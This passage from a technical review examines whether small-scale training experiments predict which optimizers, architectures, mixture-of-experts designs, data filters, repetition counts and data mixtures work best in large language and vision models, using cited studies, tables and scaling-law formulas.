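But the extra time doesn't always become negligible. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared the two optimizers on diffusion transformers, which are used mainly to generate images and video, with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss per step at every size, but its extra computation and communication between chips canceled some or all of the advantage in training time. According to *Dion3* (2026), Moonshot AI avoided much of this overhead partly because its models consist mostly of small matrices and the way it divided work among chips happened to suit Muon.

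The optimizer with the lower pretraining loss may not produce the better model after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) that, with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. In larger models, AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter.

### How many settings to try

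Tuning every option with the same number of tries is fairer than using the same settings for all of them, but it still favors options that are easy to tune. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 settings for each optimizer, then calculated how much worse the result would have been with fewer random tries. The table shows the average gap from the best of all 23 settings, measured by validation loss averaged over a run.

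| Settings tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

These averages cover two small image models and the two language models. On the language models, Muon's full advantage for the same data was only 3 to 4%, so the difference between the optimizers' shortfalls after a single try could easily hide it.

Lourie and colleagues studied how much tuning a reliable scaling law requires. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on larger ones. With four hyperparameter settings per model size, no law was visible, and with 16, the results were too scattered for a reliable fit. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. With 256, it was accurate.

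Showing which recipe is better requires trying more settings than finding an acceptable one for each recipe. Even at 4 million parameters, 16 random tries are usually enough to come within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. But with about four characters per token, that gap is almost 0.3 nat per token, many times the difference between two competitive recipes.

Larger models need fewer hyperparameter tries to get close to their best loss. Lourie and colleagues estimate an "effective number" of hyperparameters, γ, which is the number of independent directions in which changing the settings affects the loss near the optimum. With M random tries, the expected distance from the best loss shrinks roughly as M^(−2/γ). Quadrupling the number of tries therefore halves the distance if γ is 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth if γ is 1. In their experiments, γ fell toward 1 as the models grew.

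The models that need the most tuning also take the least compute to train. If data grows in proportion to parameters, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. A developer can try 256 settings at 4 million parameters with less than half a percent of the compute for a single billion-parameter run.

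### Normalization before or after each sublayer

Lourie and colleagues tested this approach on an old dispute about the Transformer. Each layer of a Transformer has two sublayers, one for attention and one that processes each token separately. A sublayer F adds its output to its input x. The network also contains normalization layers, which rescale these numbers to a standard size. The original design of 2017 put normalization after the addition (*post-norm*), and a later one put it before the sublayer (*pre-norm*):

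post-norm: y = Norm(x + F(x))

pre-norm: y = x + F(Norm(x))

With pre-norm, the residual stream x passes from layer to layer through additions alone, so the gradient can travel back the same way without going through a normalization at every layer.

Post-norm models were difficult to train, so in 2018 Baevski and Auli moved the normalization to make training more stable. In 2019 Nguyen and Salazar found that pre-norm was better in most settings, but post-norm was better for translation between languages with plenty of training data. According to Lourie and colleagues, the question was settled only in 2020, when Xiong and colleagues showed mathematically that pre-norm gives better gradients at the start of training. The advantage is largest in deep models, which are expensive to test.

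To test whether small runs could have answered the question, Lourie and colleagues trained pre-norm models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using 128 random hyperparameter settings at each size. For post-norm models, they used 511, 512 and 128 settings, respectively. By their calculations, all of these runs together took about as much compute as 4.6 runs of a one-billion-parameter model, with nearly nine-tenths going to the largest size. They left that size out of the fit so they could use it to test the predictions.

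Post-norm was harder to tune at every size. As pre-norm models grew, more of the random settings gave results close to the best one. This happened much less with post-norm, where many settings clustered around a clearly worse loss even in larger models. Models with the same loss had similar scores on simple benchmarks under either design, so loss was a fair way to compare them. Over the sizes tested, pre-norm's loss improved faster with scale, which is consistent with most developers' eventual choice of pre-norm.

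It is less clear which design would do better at sizes beyond those tested. When Lourie and colleagues fitted a separate scaling law to each design, the laws predicted that post-norm would eventually win, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they required both designs to have the same irreducible loss E. The two versions predicted the results at 134 million parameters about equally well, so the data can't show which is right.

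The separate fits are hard to trust far beyond the data, where nearly all of the predicted loss is E, because small models' losses are still too far above E to estimate it well. Lourie and colleagues found that estimates of E varied widely when they repeated the fit with different samples of runs. The separate fits by Volkova and colleagues have the same problem. They put E at 2.11 for AdamW and 1.90 for Muon, although both optimizers trained the same models on the same text. Taken literally, these values would give Muon a permanent lead of 0.21 nat.

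Imperfect tuning could also make post-norm look better at large scale than it is. If the search came closer to the best settings at 34 million parameters than at 4 million, the smallest models' losses would be too high and the fitted curve too steep, much like the line in the Kaplan study. Lourie and colleagues say post-norm's scaling law would probably benefit from more tuning, even though they already tried about four times as many settings for it as for pre-norm at these two sizes.

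Still, Lourie and colleagues knew the right answer before they started. A team in 2018 with the same results would have had to decide whether to give both designs the same E, and that decision determines the predicted winner at large scale. The team would have had a better reason to choose pre-norm, because it was much easier to tune in the small runs. A developer who can do only one full-size run can't try hundreds of settings, so a design that performs well under many settings is the safer choice even if the other has a slightly better optimum.

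## Rankings that depend on how much data each model sees

The ranking of two well-tuned recipes can still reverse depending on how much data the models get. Researchers who compare recipes at several model sizes often train every model on the same number of tokens, so larger models get fewer tokens per parameter. If the ranking reverses as the models grow, either the larger size or the fewer tokens per parameter could be the cause. A developer who plans to increase both model size and data needs to know which.

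Suppose a new recipe lowers the parameter penalty A/N^α in the Chinchilla loss formula by 10% but raises the data penalty B/D^β by 5%. Under the refitted constants, the old recipe's penalties are both about 0.36 nat with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, so the new recipe's loss is 0.018 nat lower. If the developer keeps training on 20 billion tokens as the models grow, the parameter penalty shrinks while the data penalty stays the same, and the new recipe falls behind above about 7.4 billion parameters. If the tokens grow in proportion to the parameters, both penalties shrink at nearly the same rate and the new recipe stays ahead at every larger size.

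When the pool of distinct text is fixed, longer training means more passes over the same documents, so a pool that is large enough for a proxy run may be too small for the target run. Training length can also change the ranking even when there is enough distinct text, as when SOAP and Kron overtook Muon in longer runs.

### Mixture-of-experts models trained on 130 billion tokens

An ordinary, or *dense*, Transformer uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, with several alternative versions of each layer, called experts. A router chooses which experts process each token. Adding experts therefore adds parameters but very little computation per token.

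Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, measured how much experts help at different model sizes. They trained 168 models, with 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters in use for each token and up to 512 experts. Every model saw 130 billion tokens. They tested three kinds of router: S-BASE learns which expert suits each token while spreading the tokens evenly, RL-R learns by reinforcement learning, and HASH follows a fixed rule based on the token's number in the vocabulary. The simpler version of their scaling law is

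log L = a·log N + b·log n + c·log N·log n + d

N is the number of parameters used for each token, n is the number of experts, and the logarithms are to base 10. The full version also makes the benefit level off when n is very large. Because b is negative, adding experts lowers the loss, but c is positive, so they help less as N grows. Their total effect is proportional to b + c·log N, which reaches zero at

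N_cutoff = 10^(−b/c)

Clark and colleagues report cutoffs of 937 billion parameters for S-BASE, 85 billion for RL-R and 83 billion for HASH, above which the law predicts no benefit from experts. For S-BASE, the published values b = −0.108 and c = 0.009 give a cutoff of about a trillion parameters.

The next table shows the trend behind this prediction. The last column is calculated from the exponents Clark and colleagues fitted to the S-BASE models at each size.

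| Parameters used per token | Training tokens per parameter used | Reduction in loss from 64 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 8,700 | 14% |
| 25 million | 5,200 | 12% |
| 130 million | 1,000 | 11% |
| 370 million | 350 | 9% |
| 1.3 billion | 100 | 8% |

The gain shrinks as the models grow, but the data per parameter also falls 87-fold over the same range. Even the largest dense model got five times the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, but the mixture-of-experts models may not have had enough data. The largest of these, with 64 experts, has roughly 29 billion parameters in total, so it trained on fewer than five tokens per parameter. At the predicted cutoff of 937 billion parameters, even a dense model would get only 0.14 tokens per parameter. A developer following the Chinchilla ratio would train it on almost 19 trillion tokens.

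Clark and colleagues warned that the cutoffs depend heavily on the number of tokens and should rise with more training. In a small test, they trained 15-million-parameter models with the HASH router for four times as long. The loss fell by 0.05 for the dense model and by 0.07 for the one with 512 experts, so at this size, at least, extra data helped the mixture-of-experts model more.

The predicted cutoff is also very sensitive to rounding. A value of c that rounds to 0.009 could be anywhere from 0.0085 to 0.0095, which puts the S-BASE cutoff between about 230 billion and 5 trillion parameters. For RL-R, Clark and colleagues calculated that a change of 0.01 in b would move the cutoff to 9 billion. They therefore trained one RL-R model that uses about 7 billion parameters per token, and it clearly beat a dense model of the same size. This result makes a cutoff as low as 9 billion unlikely,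 but it provides little evidence about a cutoff of 85 billion.

### Longer training and smaller experts

Of the five earlier scaling laws that *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares, only the one by Clark and colleagues leaves out the amount of training data. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, included it and also varied the size of the experts. Their *granularity*, G, is the number of smaller experts that replace each full-size one. The router then sends each token to G small experts instead of one large one, so the model still uses the same number of parameters per token. Their law is

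L = E + (g/G^γ + a)/P^α + b/D^β

P is the total number of parameters, including those of experts that a given token doesn't use, and E is again the irreducible loss. Dense models follow the same formula without the granularity term. The fitted constants are:

| Constant | Mixture of experts | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| a | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| α | 0.115 | 0.126 |
| b | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| β | 0.147 | 0.127 |
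| g | 2.1 | – |
| γ | 0.58 | – |
| E | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Krajewski and colleagues used these fits to find the best model size, training length and granularity for each compute budget. With 10²⁰ FLOPs, a mixture-of-experts model should match a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute. Above 10²⁵ FLOPs, the dense model should need more than 40 times as much. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are more efficient at every size and that their advantage grows with scale, the opposite of the earlier prediction.

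They attribute the disagreement to the fixed 130 billion training tokens. They argue that mixture-of-experts models need longer training to become competitive, so if the models grow while the data stays fixed, both kinds eventually become so undertrained that the dense one wins. But their own constants don't support this. At 130 billion tokens, the data penalty is 0.72 nat for the mixture of experts and 1.04 for the dense model. Dense models have a slightly lower parameter penalty at very large sizes, but with full-size experts the difference never exceeds about 0.05 nat. The formula therefore predicts that mixture-of-experts models win at every size with 130 billion tokens. Their data penalty is higher than the dense model's only for training runs shorter than about 1,300 tokens.

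*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 2,000 trained models, gives better evidence that data matters. When the models used 10 or 20 million parameters per token, mixtures of experts consistently failed to beat dense models. At 50 million and above, even badly configured ones often won. To separate the effects of size and data, Li and colleagues trained the models at 10 million on 20 times as much data and those at 20 million on five times as much. The results then resembled those at 50 million. A developer who tested mixtures of experts only at the smallest size, with the original amount of data, would have rejected them.

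Li and colleagues' experiments also suggest another reason why the gain shrank for Clark and colleagues, who sent each token to one full-size expert. Sending each token to two half-size experts worked better for the same computation per token. The best expert size also fell as the models grew. It was between a quarter and a half of full size for models using 50 million parameters per token, between an eighth and a quarter at 110 million, and an eighth or less at 300 million. Full-size experts are therefore a worse choice for larger models, which would make the benefit of experts seem to fade with scale even if every model had enough data. Muon's benefit also seemed to fade with scale when researchers kept its weight decay fixed.

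Krajewski and colleagues predict that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with scale, but this is less certain than that the advantage exists. Their mixture-of-experts models had 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters in total, but because they had 64 times the usual feed-forward parameters, each token used only about one parameter in 43, or roughly 3 to 86 million. Even the largest model, trained for the longest time they tried, would need only about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so the predicted 40-fold saving extrapolates over a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute. The prediction also depends on the fit for dense models, which takes its irreducible loss from the mixture-of-experts fit.

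Estimates of the saving also differ widely. Clark and colleagues calculate that a model with 32 experts using 110 million parameters per token matches a dense model with 370 million, only a 3.4-fold saving in compute for the same number of tokens. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites experiments on models with more than 50 billion parameters in which mixtures of experts matched or beat dense models with the same or less compute per token. These results support using experts in large models but don't establish that their advantage keeps growing.

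### What open-weight developers use in 2026

Most developers of leading models with downloadable weights now use mixtures of experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and a smaller version with 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). That model also uses 49 billion parameters per token, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a system that the American nonprofit Ai2 has built for training mixtures of experts with trillions of parameters.

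These models don't directly refute Clark and colleagues. DeepSeek and Mistral use 49 billion parameters per token, below the lowest predicted cutoff of 83 billion. DeepSeek also trained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens, about 250 times the number assumed in the law. Neither company has published a comparison with a dense model of similar cost. Developers also choose mixtures of experts partly because using few parameters per token makes a finished model cheaper to run, a benefit that training loss doesn't measure.

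In small experiments, Li and colleagues found that adding a shared expert, which processes every token, never helped and often hurt. Yet the large model DeepSeek-V4 has shared experts. They may become useful in larger models or with much longer training, or DeepSeek may have kept a component that brings no benefit. Deciding between these explanations would require a comparison at the larger size.

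### Vision Transformers and convolutional networks

The best-known reversal caused by the amount of training data comes from image recognition. Until 2020, most researchers used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. This design builds in the useful assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues instead cut each image into patches and fed them to a nearly standard Transformer, which has to learn most of these patterns from examples.

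"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" reports that Vision Transformers trained only on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labeled images, scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. The large Vision Transformer also did worse than the smaller one. The order changed with pretraining on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 303 million images. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large Vision Transformer pretrained this way classified 87.76% of ImageNet test images correctly. A very large convolutional network pretrained on the same collection scored 87.54% and took more than 14 times as much processor time to train. A team that could experiment only on ImageNet would have had good reason to drop the Vision Transformer.

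In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) argued that there was little evidence for the common view that convolutional networks scale worse than Vision Transformers, because most comparisons used old convolutional designs trained with much less compute. They trained a newer convolutional network on about 4 billion images, tuning the learning rate for each training length. After fine-tuning, it reached 90.3% accuracy on ImageNet with about 110,000 processor hours of pretraining. They estimated that a Vision Transformer that had scored 90.2% would need 120,000 hours on the same hardware. Small differences mean little here, because they took the Vision Transformer scores from other papers and optimized their own network for that hardware. Vision Transformers still do worse on small datasets, but their lead on larger ones probably came at least partly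 from comparisons with outdated or undertrained convolutional networks.

### Filtered data in longer runs

Filtering web data removes poor examples but leaves fewer distinct ones, so a long enough training run has to repeat the good ones many times. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) measured this trade-off with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. It kept model size fixed and varied only the length of training. A popular filter kept about a tenth of the full pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, choosing those whose image and caption matched best.

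After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, models trained on the filtered data led by an average of 7.5 percentage points across 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million examples, the unfiltered data gave better results. By then, the models had trained on each filtered example about 35 times, but on each unfiltered one only three or four times. In the shortest runs, keeping the best-matching 10 to 20% of the data worked best and keeping 40% worked worst, but in runs 20 times as long, the order reversed.

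Goyal and colleagues start from a power law, y = a·n^b + d, where y is the error after n examples and b is negative. A larger |b| means that the data is more useful. They assume that repetition weakens b exponentially:

b_(k+1) = b·(1/2)^(k/τ)

Here b_(k+1) applies when the model sees an example for the (k+1)th time, and τ is the number of repetitions that halves the example's usefulness. Suppose filtered data starts 1.5 times as useful as unfiltered data, both have the same τ, and the filter keeps a tenth of the pool. The filtered examples then repeat ten times as often, and after about 0.65τ repetitions, another pass over them is less useful than training on unfiltered data. The final scores cross later because the model trained on filtered data has built up a lead.

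A developer who chooses a filter using short runs will therefore tend to pick one that is too strict for a long run on the same pool. The exact point at which the ranking reverses applies only to this setup. CLIP learns by comparing examples with one another, and a pool ten times as large contains a hundred times as many pairs. Goyal and colleagues note that this could delay the reversal well beyond 40 repetitions.

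### Repeated data in larger models

The best number of repetitions can also depend on model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* reports language-model experiments from October 2026 with a fixed pool of 100 million tokens from one target subject or source. This pool made up 80% of the training text, and the rest was general web text, so each additional pass over the pool added 125 million tokens to the run. The table gives the loss on held-out text for the Wikipedia-derived pool. A dash marks an untested combination.

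| Repetitions | 35 million parameters | 50 million | 80 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.229 | – | 2.977 |
| 16 | – | 3.014 | 2.912 |
| 24 | 3.005 | 2.930 | 2.905 |
| 32 | – | 2.910 | – |
| 36 | 2.941 | – | 3.044 |
| 48 | 2.927 | 2.943 | – |

The ranking of 24 and 36 repetitions reverses between 35 and 80 million parameters. Both gaps (0.064 and 0.139 nat) are far larger than the spread between random seeds, which was below 0.01 nat for these runs. With 36 repetitions, the 80-million-parameter model also did 0.103 nat worse than the 35-million-parameter one, though both trained on the same amount of the same text. The larger model presumably memorized more of the pool, which doesn't help with new text.

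The simplest formula in the study has one term that falls with repetition and another that rises with both repetition and model size:

L = A_N + B/√r + P·N·r

Here r is the number of repetitions, A_N is a constant for each model size, and B and P are positive constants. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best number of repetitions:

r* = (B/(2PN))^(2/3)

Doubling the model size therefore lowers r* by 37%. At 35 million parameters, 48 repetitions worked best, so this rule predicts about 27 at 80 million, close to the measured best of 24. The rule becomes less accurate over longer extrapolations. For a pool of mathematics and code, the fitted formula predicted that 4 repetitions would be best at 520 million parameters, but 8 did better.

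The advantage of less repetition was much larger at that size. On mathematics and code, 16 repetitions beat 8 by 0.007 nat at 50 million parameters, but 8 repetitions, with half as much training, won by 0.104 nat at 80 million and by more than 0.5 at 520 million. On a collection of court decisions, training the 520-million-parameter model with the repetition count that was best at 80 million would have raised the loss by 2.49 nats compared with the best count tested.

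To avoid such mistakes, the study extended the trends from models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters and shortlisted the three most promising of the seven counts for each pool. On medical papers and court decisions, the shortlist included the best of the seven at both 200 and 520 million parameters. Running the small models and only the shortlisted large ones would have taken about a third of the compute of testing all seven counts at 520 million.

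All these experiments used one pool size, one mixture and one family of models, with the same learning rate and weight decay at every model size. Stronger weight decay might have let the larger models tolerate more repetition, so some of the reversal could come from tuning. More repetition also meant more general text and a longer learning-rate schedule, so the curves show the combined effect of all three.

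The result also depends on how training length changes with model size. The study cites concurrent work by Jingwei Li and colleagues, who kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed and found that the best number of repetitions rose slightly as models grew. A developer applying either result needs to know how both the pool and the training length will change between the proxy and target runs.

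## Choosing training data with small proxy models

Developers usually choose training data by training the same small model on each candidate corpus, ranking the results and using the best corpus to train the larger target model. The choice can greatly affect how much training a model needs. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) adjusted the proportions of 64 kinds of text for models with a billion parameters. Their best mixture needed a third as many training steps to match the final performance of a mixture that included each kind in proportion to the amount available.

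### Counting correct decisions

*Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs of options for which the proxy runs pick the one that wins at the target scale. With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and random guessing gets about half of them right.

In *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched a pool of 90,000 instructions and answers for the best subset for fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on seven of the candidate subsets. They scored the models by their average over four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

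| Subset | Score at 1.5 billion | Rank | Score at 7 billion | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41.96 | 2 | 51.92 | 1 |
| B | 42.23 | 1 | 51.90 | 2 |
| C | 36.29 | 4 | 51.76 | 3 |
| D | 34.79 | 5 | 50.33 | 4 |
| E | 39.06 | 3 | 49.22 | 5 |
| F | 25.74 | 7 | 44.54 | 6 |
| G | 25.90 | 6 | 39.47 | 7 |

Seven subsets make 21 pairs. The small model puts four of them in the wrong order (A and B, C and E, D and E, F and G), so its decision accuracy is 17/21, or 81%. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.82.

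Decision accuracy counts every wrong pair equally, but some wrong choices lose many more points than others. A developer who chose B, the winner at 1.5 billion parameters, would lose only 0.02 points at 7 billion. E, however, scored 2.8 points higher than C in the small model and 2.5 points lower in the large one. When Wu and colleagues repeated one selection procedure at 1.5 billion with three random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so noise alone probably doesn't explain that reversal.

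### 25 corpora at 14 model sizes

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured decision accuracy for pretraining data on a much larger scale. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. This took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The corpora include web collections such as C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM, and variants that leave out code or Reddit posts, filter more strictly, or blend two collections. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio. The billion-parameter models were the targets, and the better corpus in each pair was the one whose target models had higher accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, averaged over the three seeds.

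Models with 150 million parameters correctly ranked about 80% of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 corpora, leaving about 60 pairs in the wrong order. Each of these runs takes about 2% of the compute of a target run, so a developer can test all 25 corpora with about half the compute of one target run. The share of pairs ranked correctly rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute spent on the proxies. Unfinished runs, which are unreliable for comparing optimizers, predicted the better corpus as well as finished runs of smaller models that used the same compute.

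Results on some tests were far easier to predict than on others. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the proxies gave useful rankings with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. MMLU was also easy to predict. HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, took much more compute. SocialIQA, about everyday social situations, was hard to predict at every size. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than guesses until Magnusson and colleagues used partly trained versions of the target models.

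To rank two corpora correctly, a test has to separate their scores by more than the noise between seeds. MMLU does this because its scores vary little between seeds, and ARC Easy does because its scores differ widely between corpora. Even for the billion-parameter models, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some corpora on most tests.

Small proxies can rank corpora better when they are scored on the probability they give the correct answer instead of on accuracy. A small model that fails every programming problem scores zero whatever its training data, but it may still give the correct program a higher probability after training on some corpora than on others. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked corpora by this probability, decision accuracy on two programming tests rose from near chance to about 80%. It also passed 80% on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag with 0.01%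 of the target's compute, roughly what a 10-million-parameter model needs. The change didn't help on two mathematics tests, and plain accuracy tended to give better rankings for proxies close to the target's size.

The 80% figure is for a 50-fold increase in compute, from a model with 150 million parameters to one with a billion. The step from the bottom of Reflection AI's ladder to its target is much larger.

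### Why extrapolation did no better than a simple ranking

Magnusson and colleagues also tried to predict which corpus would be better by using scaling laws. Their standard method fits a power law in compute, plus an irreducible loss, to each corpus's losses at three or more model sizes, then converts the extrapolated loss into test accuracy with an S-shaped curve. They tested eight versions, and none identified the better corpus more often than ranking the corpora at one model size with the same compute. This is surprising because a fitted curve can predict that one corpus will overtake another, while ranking at one size means assuming that the order will stay the same.

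Extrapolation magnifies noise, however. Suppose a developer measures the gap between two corpora at two sizes and gets g₁ and g₂, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. Extending the straight line by another equal step predicts a gap of 2g₂ − g₁, with noise of √5·σ, or about 2.2σ. The simple ranking uses g₂ alone, with noise of only σ. It ignores any real change in the gap, but it still does better unless that change is much larger than the noise. As Magnusson and colleagues point out, its high accuracy suggests that few pairs of corpora really change places. The measured curves often cross, but it is hard to tell which crossings are real.

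Fitting a curve also takes more compute: training models with 60, 90 and 150 million parameters uses 56% more than training only the largest. The developer could instead spend that compute on a single larger proxy, which is a better guide.

Researchers who compare architectures on the same text can require every curve to have the same irreducible loss E. But models trained on different corpora can have different errors on a given test even with unlimited compute, so each curve needs its own E, which small runs estimate badly. Even when fitted to every size below the target, the better versions missed the final accuracy by about 3 points on average. Such errors can change the ranking if they differ between corpora.

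### One learning rate for every corpus

Magnusson and colleagues calculated the learning rate and batch size from model size, so all 25 corpora got the same settings. Wang and colleagues object that, in practice, a company training the large model will tune its settings for the chosen corpus. They argue that developers should look for the corpus with the lowest loss after tuning, which may not be the one that does best under shared settings.

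In a 2026 ICLR paper, Wang and colleagues compared the DCLM dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on each, at two similar and reasonable learning rates. Averaged over three seeds, DCLM had the better validation loss and the better average on five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the stricter version won on both at the slightly higher rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that DCLM's looser deduplication favors a lower learning rate. Changing the batch size or weight decay affected the rankings less.

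Tuning separately for each corpus takes many more runs. Wang and colleagues instead propose training all the proxies at a very low learning rate, between 0.000001 and 0.00001, compared with the usual 0.0003 for a model of this size. The proxies learn much less at these rates, but their ranking better predicts the ranking of well-tuned large models.

A single training step shows why this could work. With learning rate η, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

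Δℓ ≈ −η·a + (η²/2)·c

Here a measures how well the direction that improves predictions on the training corpus matches the one that improves them on the validation text. The curvature c measures how quickly that benefit disappears as the step gets longer. Suppose corpus 1 has the better match but also the higher curvature. It lowers the loss more than corpus 2 only if

η < 2(a₁ − a₂)/(c₁ − c₂)

At a low enough learning rate, only the match matters. Wang and colleagues argue that ranking corpora by this match gives much the same order at different model sizes, and that this order predicts how the corpora rank after tuning. They prove a related result for random-feature models, which are simplified networks that train only their last layer. If such a network is wide enough and its learning rate is low enough, it will very probably rank two corpora in the same order as an infinitely wide network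 would. Ordinary language models train all their layers, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof.

Wang and colleagues compared 23 corpora, or 253 pairs, in more than 20,000 training runs, tuning the large models separately for each corpus. With standard learning rates, rankings from three kinds of small model each had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from GPT-2 Large. With learning rates below 0.0001, all three correlations rose above 0.92. Choosing a corpus with small models trained at standard rates could raise the target model's validation loss by more than 0.25, far more than a better optimizer could recover.

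If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.75 corresponds to a decision accuracy of about 78%, and 0.92 to about 88%. Standard proxies were therefore about as reliable here as in DataDecide, and using the low learning rate cut their mistakes by nearly half.

The main results may overstate how well the method works, though. Wang and colleagues measured loss on held-out text from The Pile, a large collection of many kinds of writing, and ten of the 23 corpora were variations on The Pile. A low learning rate favors corpora that resemble the validation text, so the method should do especially well in this setup. This is less of a worry because the method also improved the rankings on nearly all the individual benchmarks. No target model had more than a billion parameters. All the runs went through their data only once, so the results may not apply to training that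 repeats data.

### Do the best proportions change with scale?

Most developers train on a mixture of web pages, code, books and other text, and use small models to choose the proportions. In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued that mixtures keep the same ranking whatever the model size or length of training. They trained 512 models with a million parameters each on different mixtures of 17 parts of The Pile, then fitted a statistical model that predicts loss on web text from the proportions. Its predicted ranking of 64 new mixtures had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their actual ranking at a billion parameters. Together, the 512 small runs took about 2% of the compute of one large run. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the recommended mixture averaged 56.5% on 13 benchmarks, compared with 54.5% for a mixture chosen by people and 56.4% for one chosen using billion-parameter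 proxies.

Chen and colleagues got a much lower correlation of 0.73 with models of one million parameters, and got above 0.89 only with models of at least 15 million. Most of this disagreement may come from how the two teams count parameters. Chen and colleagues note that the "1M" model in the public RegMix code has closer to 15 million parameters. Liu and colleagues probably get the smaller number because they leave the embedding table out of their count, as the 2020 scaling study did.

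The mixtures in RegMix also differed widely. Among the one-billion-parameter models, one trained on 62% general web text averaged 47.9% on the benchmarks, while another trained on 0.6% averaged 43.7%. A difference that large can show up even in tiny models, especially when the measure is loss on web text, but choosing between two good mixtures is harder.

In *AutoScale*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) report that the best mixture changes with scale. They optimized the proportions of seven kinds of text for a 774-million-parameter model at two training lengths, then tested each mixture at both lengths. The table gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

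| Mixture | 0.3 billion tokens | 1.2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal proportions | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| Optimized for 0.3 billion | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| Optimized for 1.2 billion | 46.31 | 26.97 |

Each optimized mixture wins at the training length it was optimized for, but only by about 0.004 nat, which could easily be noise. Both beat equal proportions by about 0.04 nat. The experiment is therefore good evidence for optimizing the mixture but weak evidence for a reversal. Even the longer run used fewer than two tokens per parameter, so we can also infer little from it about the lengths at which developers normally train.

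The theory behind AutoScale gives a better reason to expect a shift. Suppose each kind of text i contributes βᵢ·Nᵢ^(−γᵢ) to the loss, where Nᵢ is the number of its tokens in the mixture. With the best split of a fixed total, one more token of any kind lowers the loss by the same amount, so βᵢγᵢ·Nᵢ^(−γᵢ−1) is equal for all of them. For two kinds of text this gives

N₁ ∝ N₂^((1 + γ₂)/(1 + γ₁))

If γ is 0.5 for encyclopedia articles and 0.2 for web pages, the best number of encyclopedia tokens grows as the number of web tokens raised to the power 0.8. A mixture that starts half and half should be 20% encyclopedia once the number of web tokens has grown a thousandfold. In the mixtures that Kang and colleagues fitted, Wikipedia and scientific papers likewise had large shares in short runs, while varied web text dominated in longer ones.

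The best mix of training data can also depend on model size. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, trained models of three sizes on a mixture of mathematics and factual text. Going from the small model to the large one lowered the loss on factual text 4.3 times as much as going from small to medium, compared with 2.4 times for mathematics. They found that larger models do best with more factual text and less mathematics and code. Their scaling law lets the effect of each kind of text vary with model size. They fitted it to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters and used it to choose the data for one with 55 billion. Their method needed half as much compute as earlier ones to find a good mixture and improved benchmark results by up to 3%.

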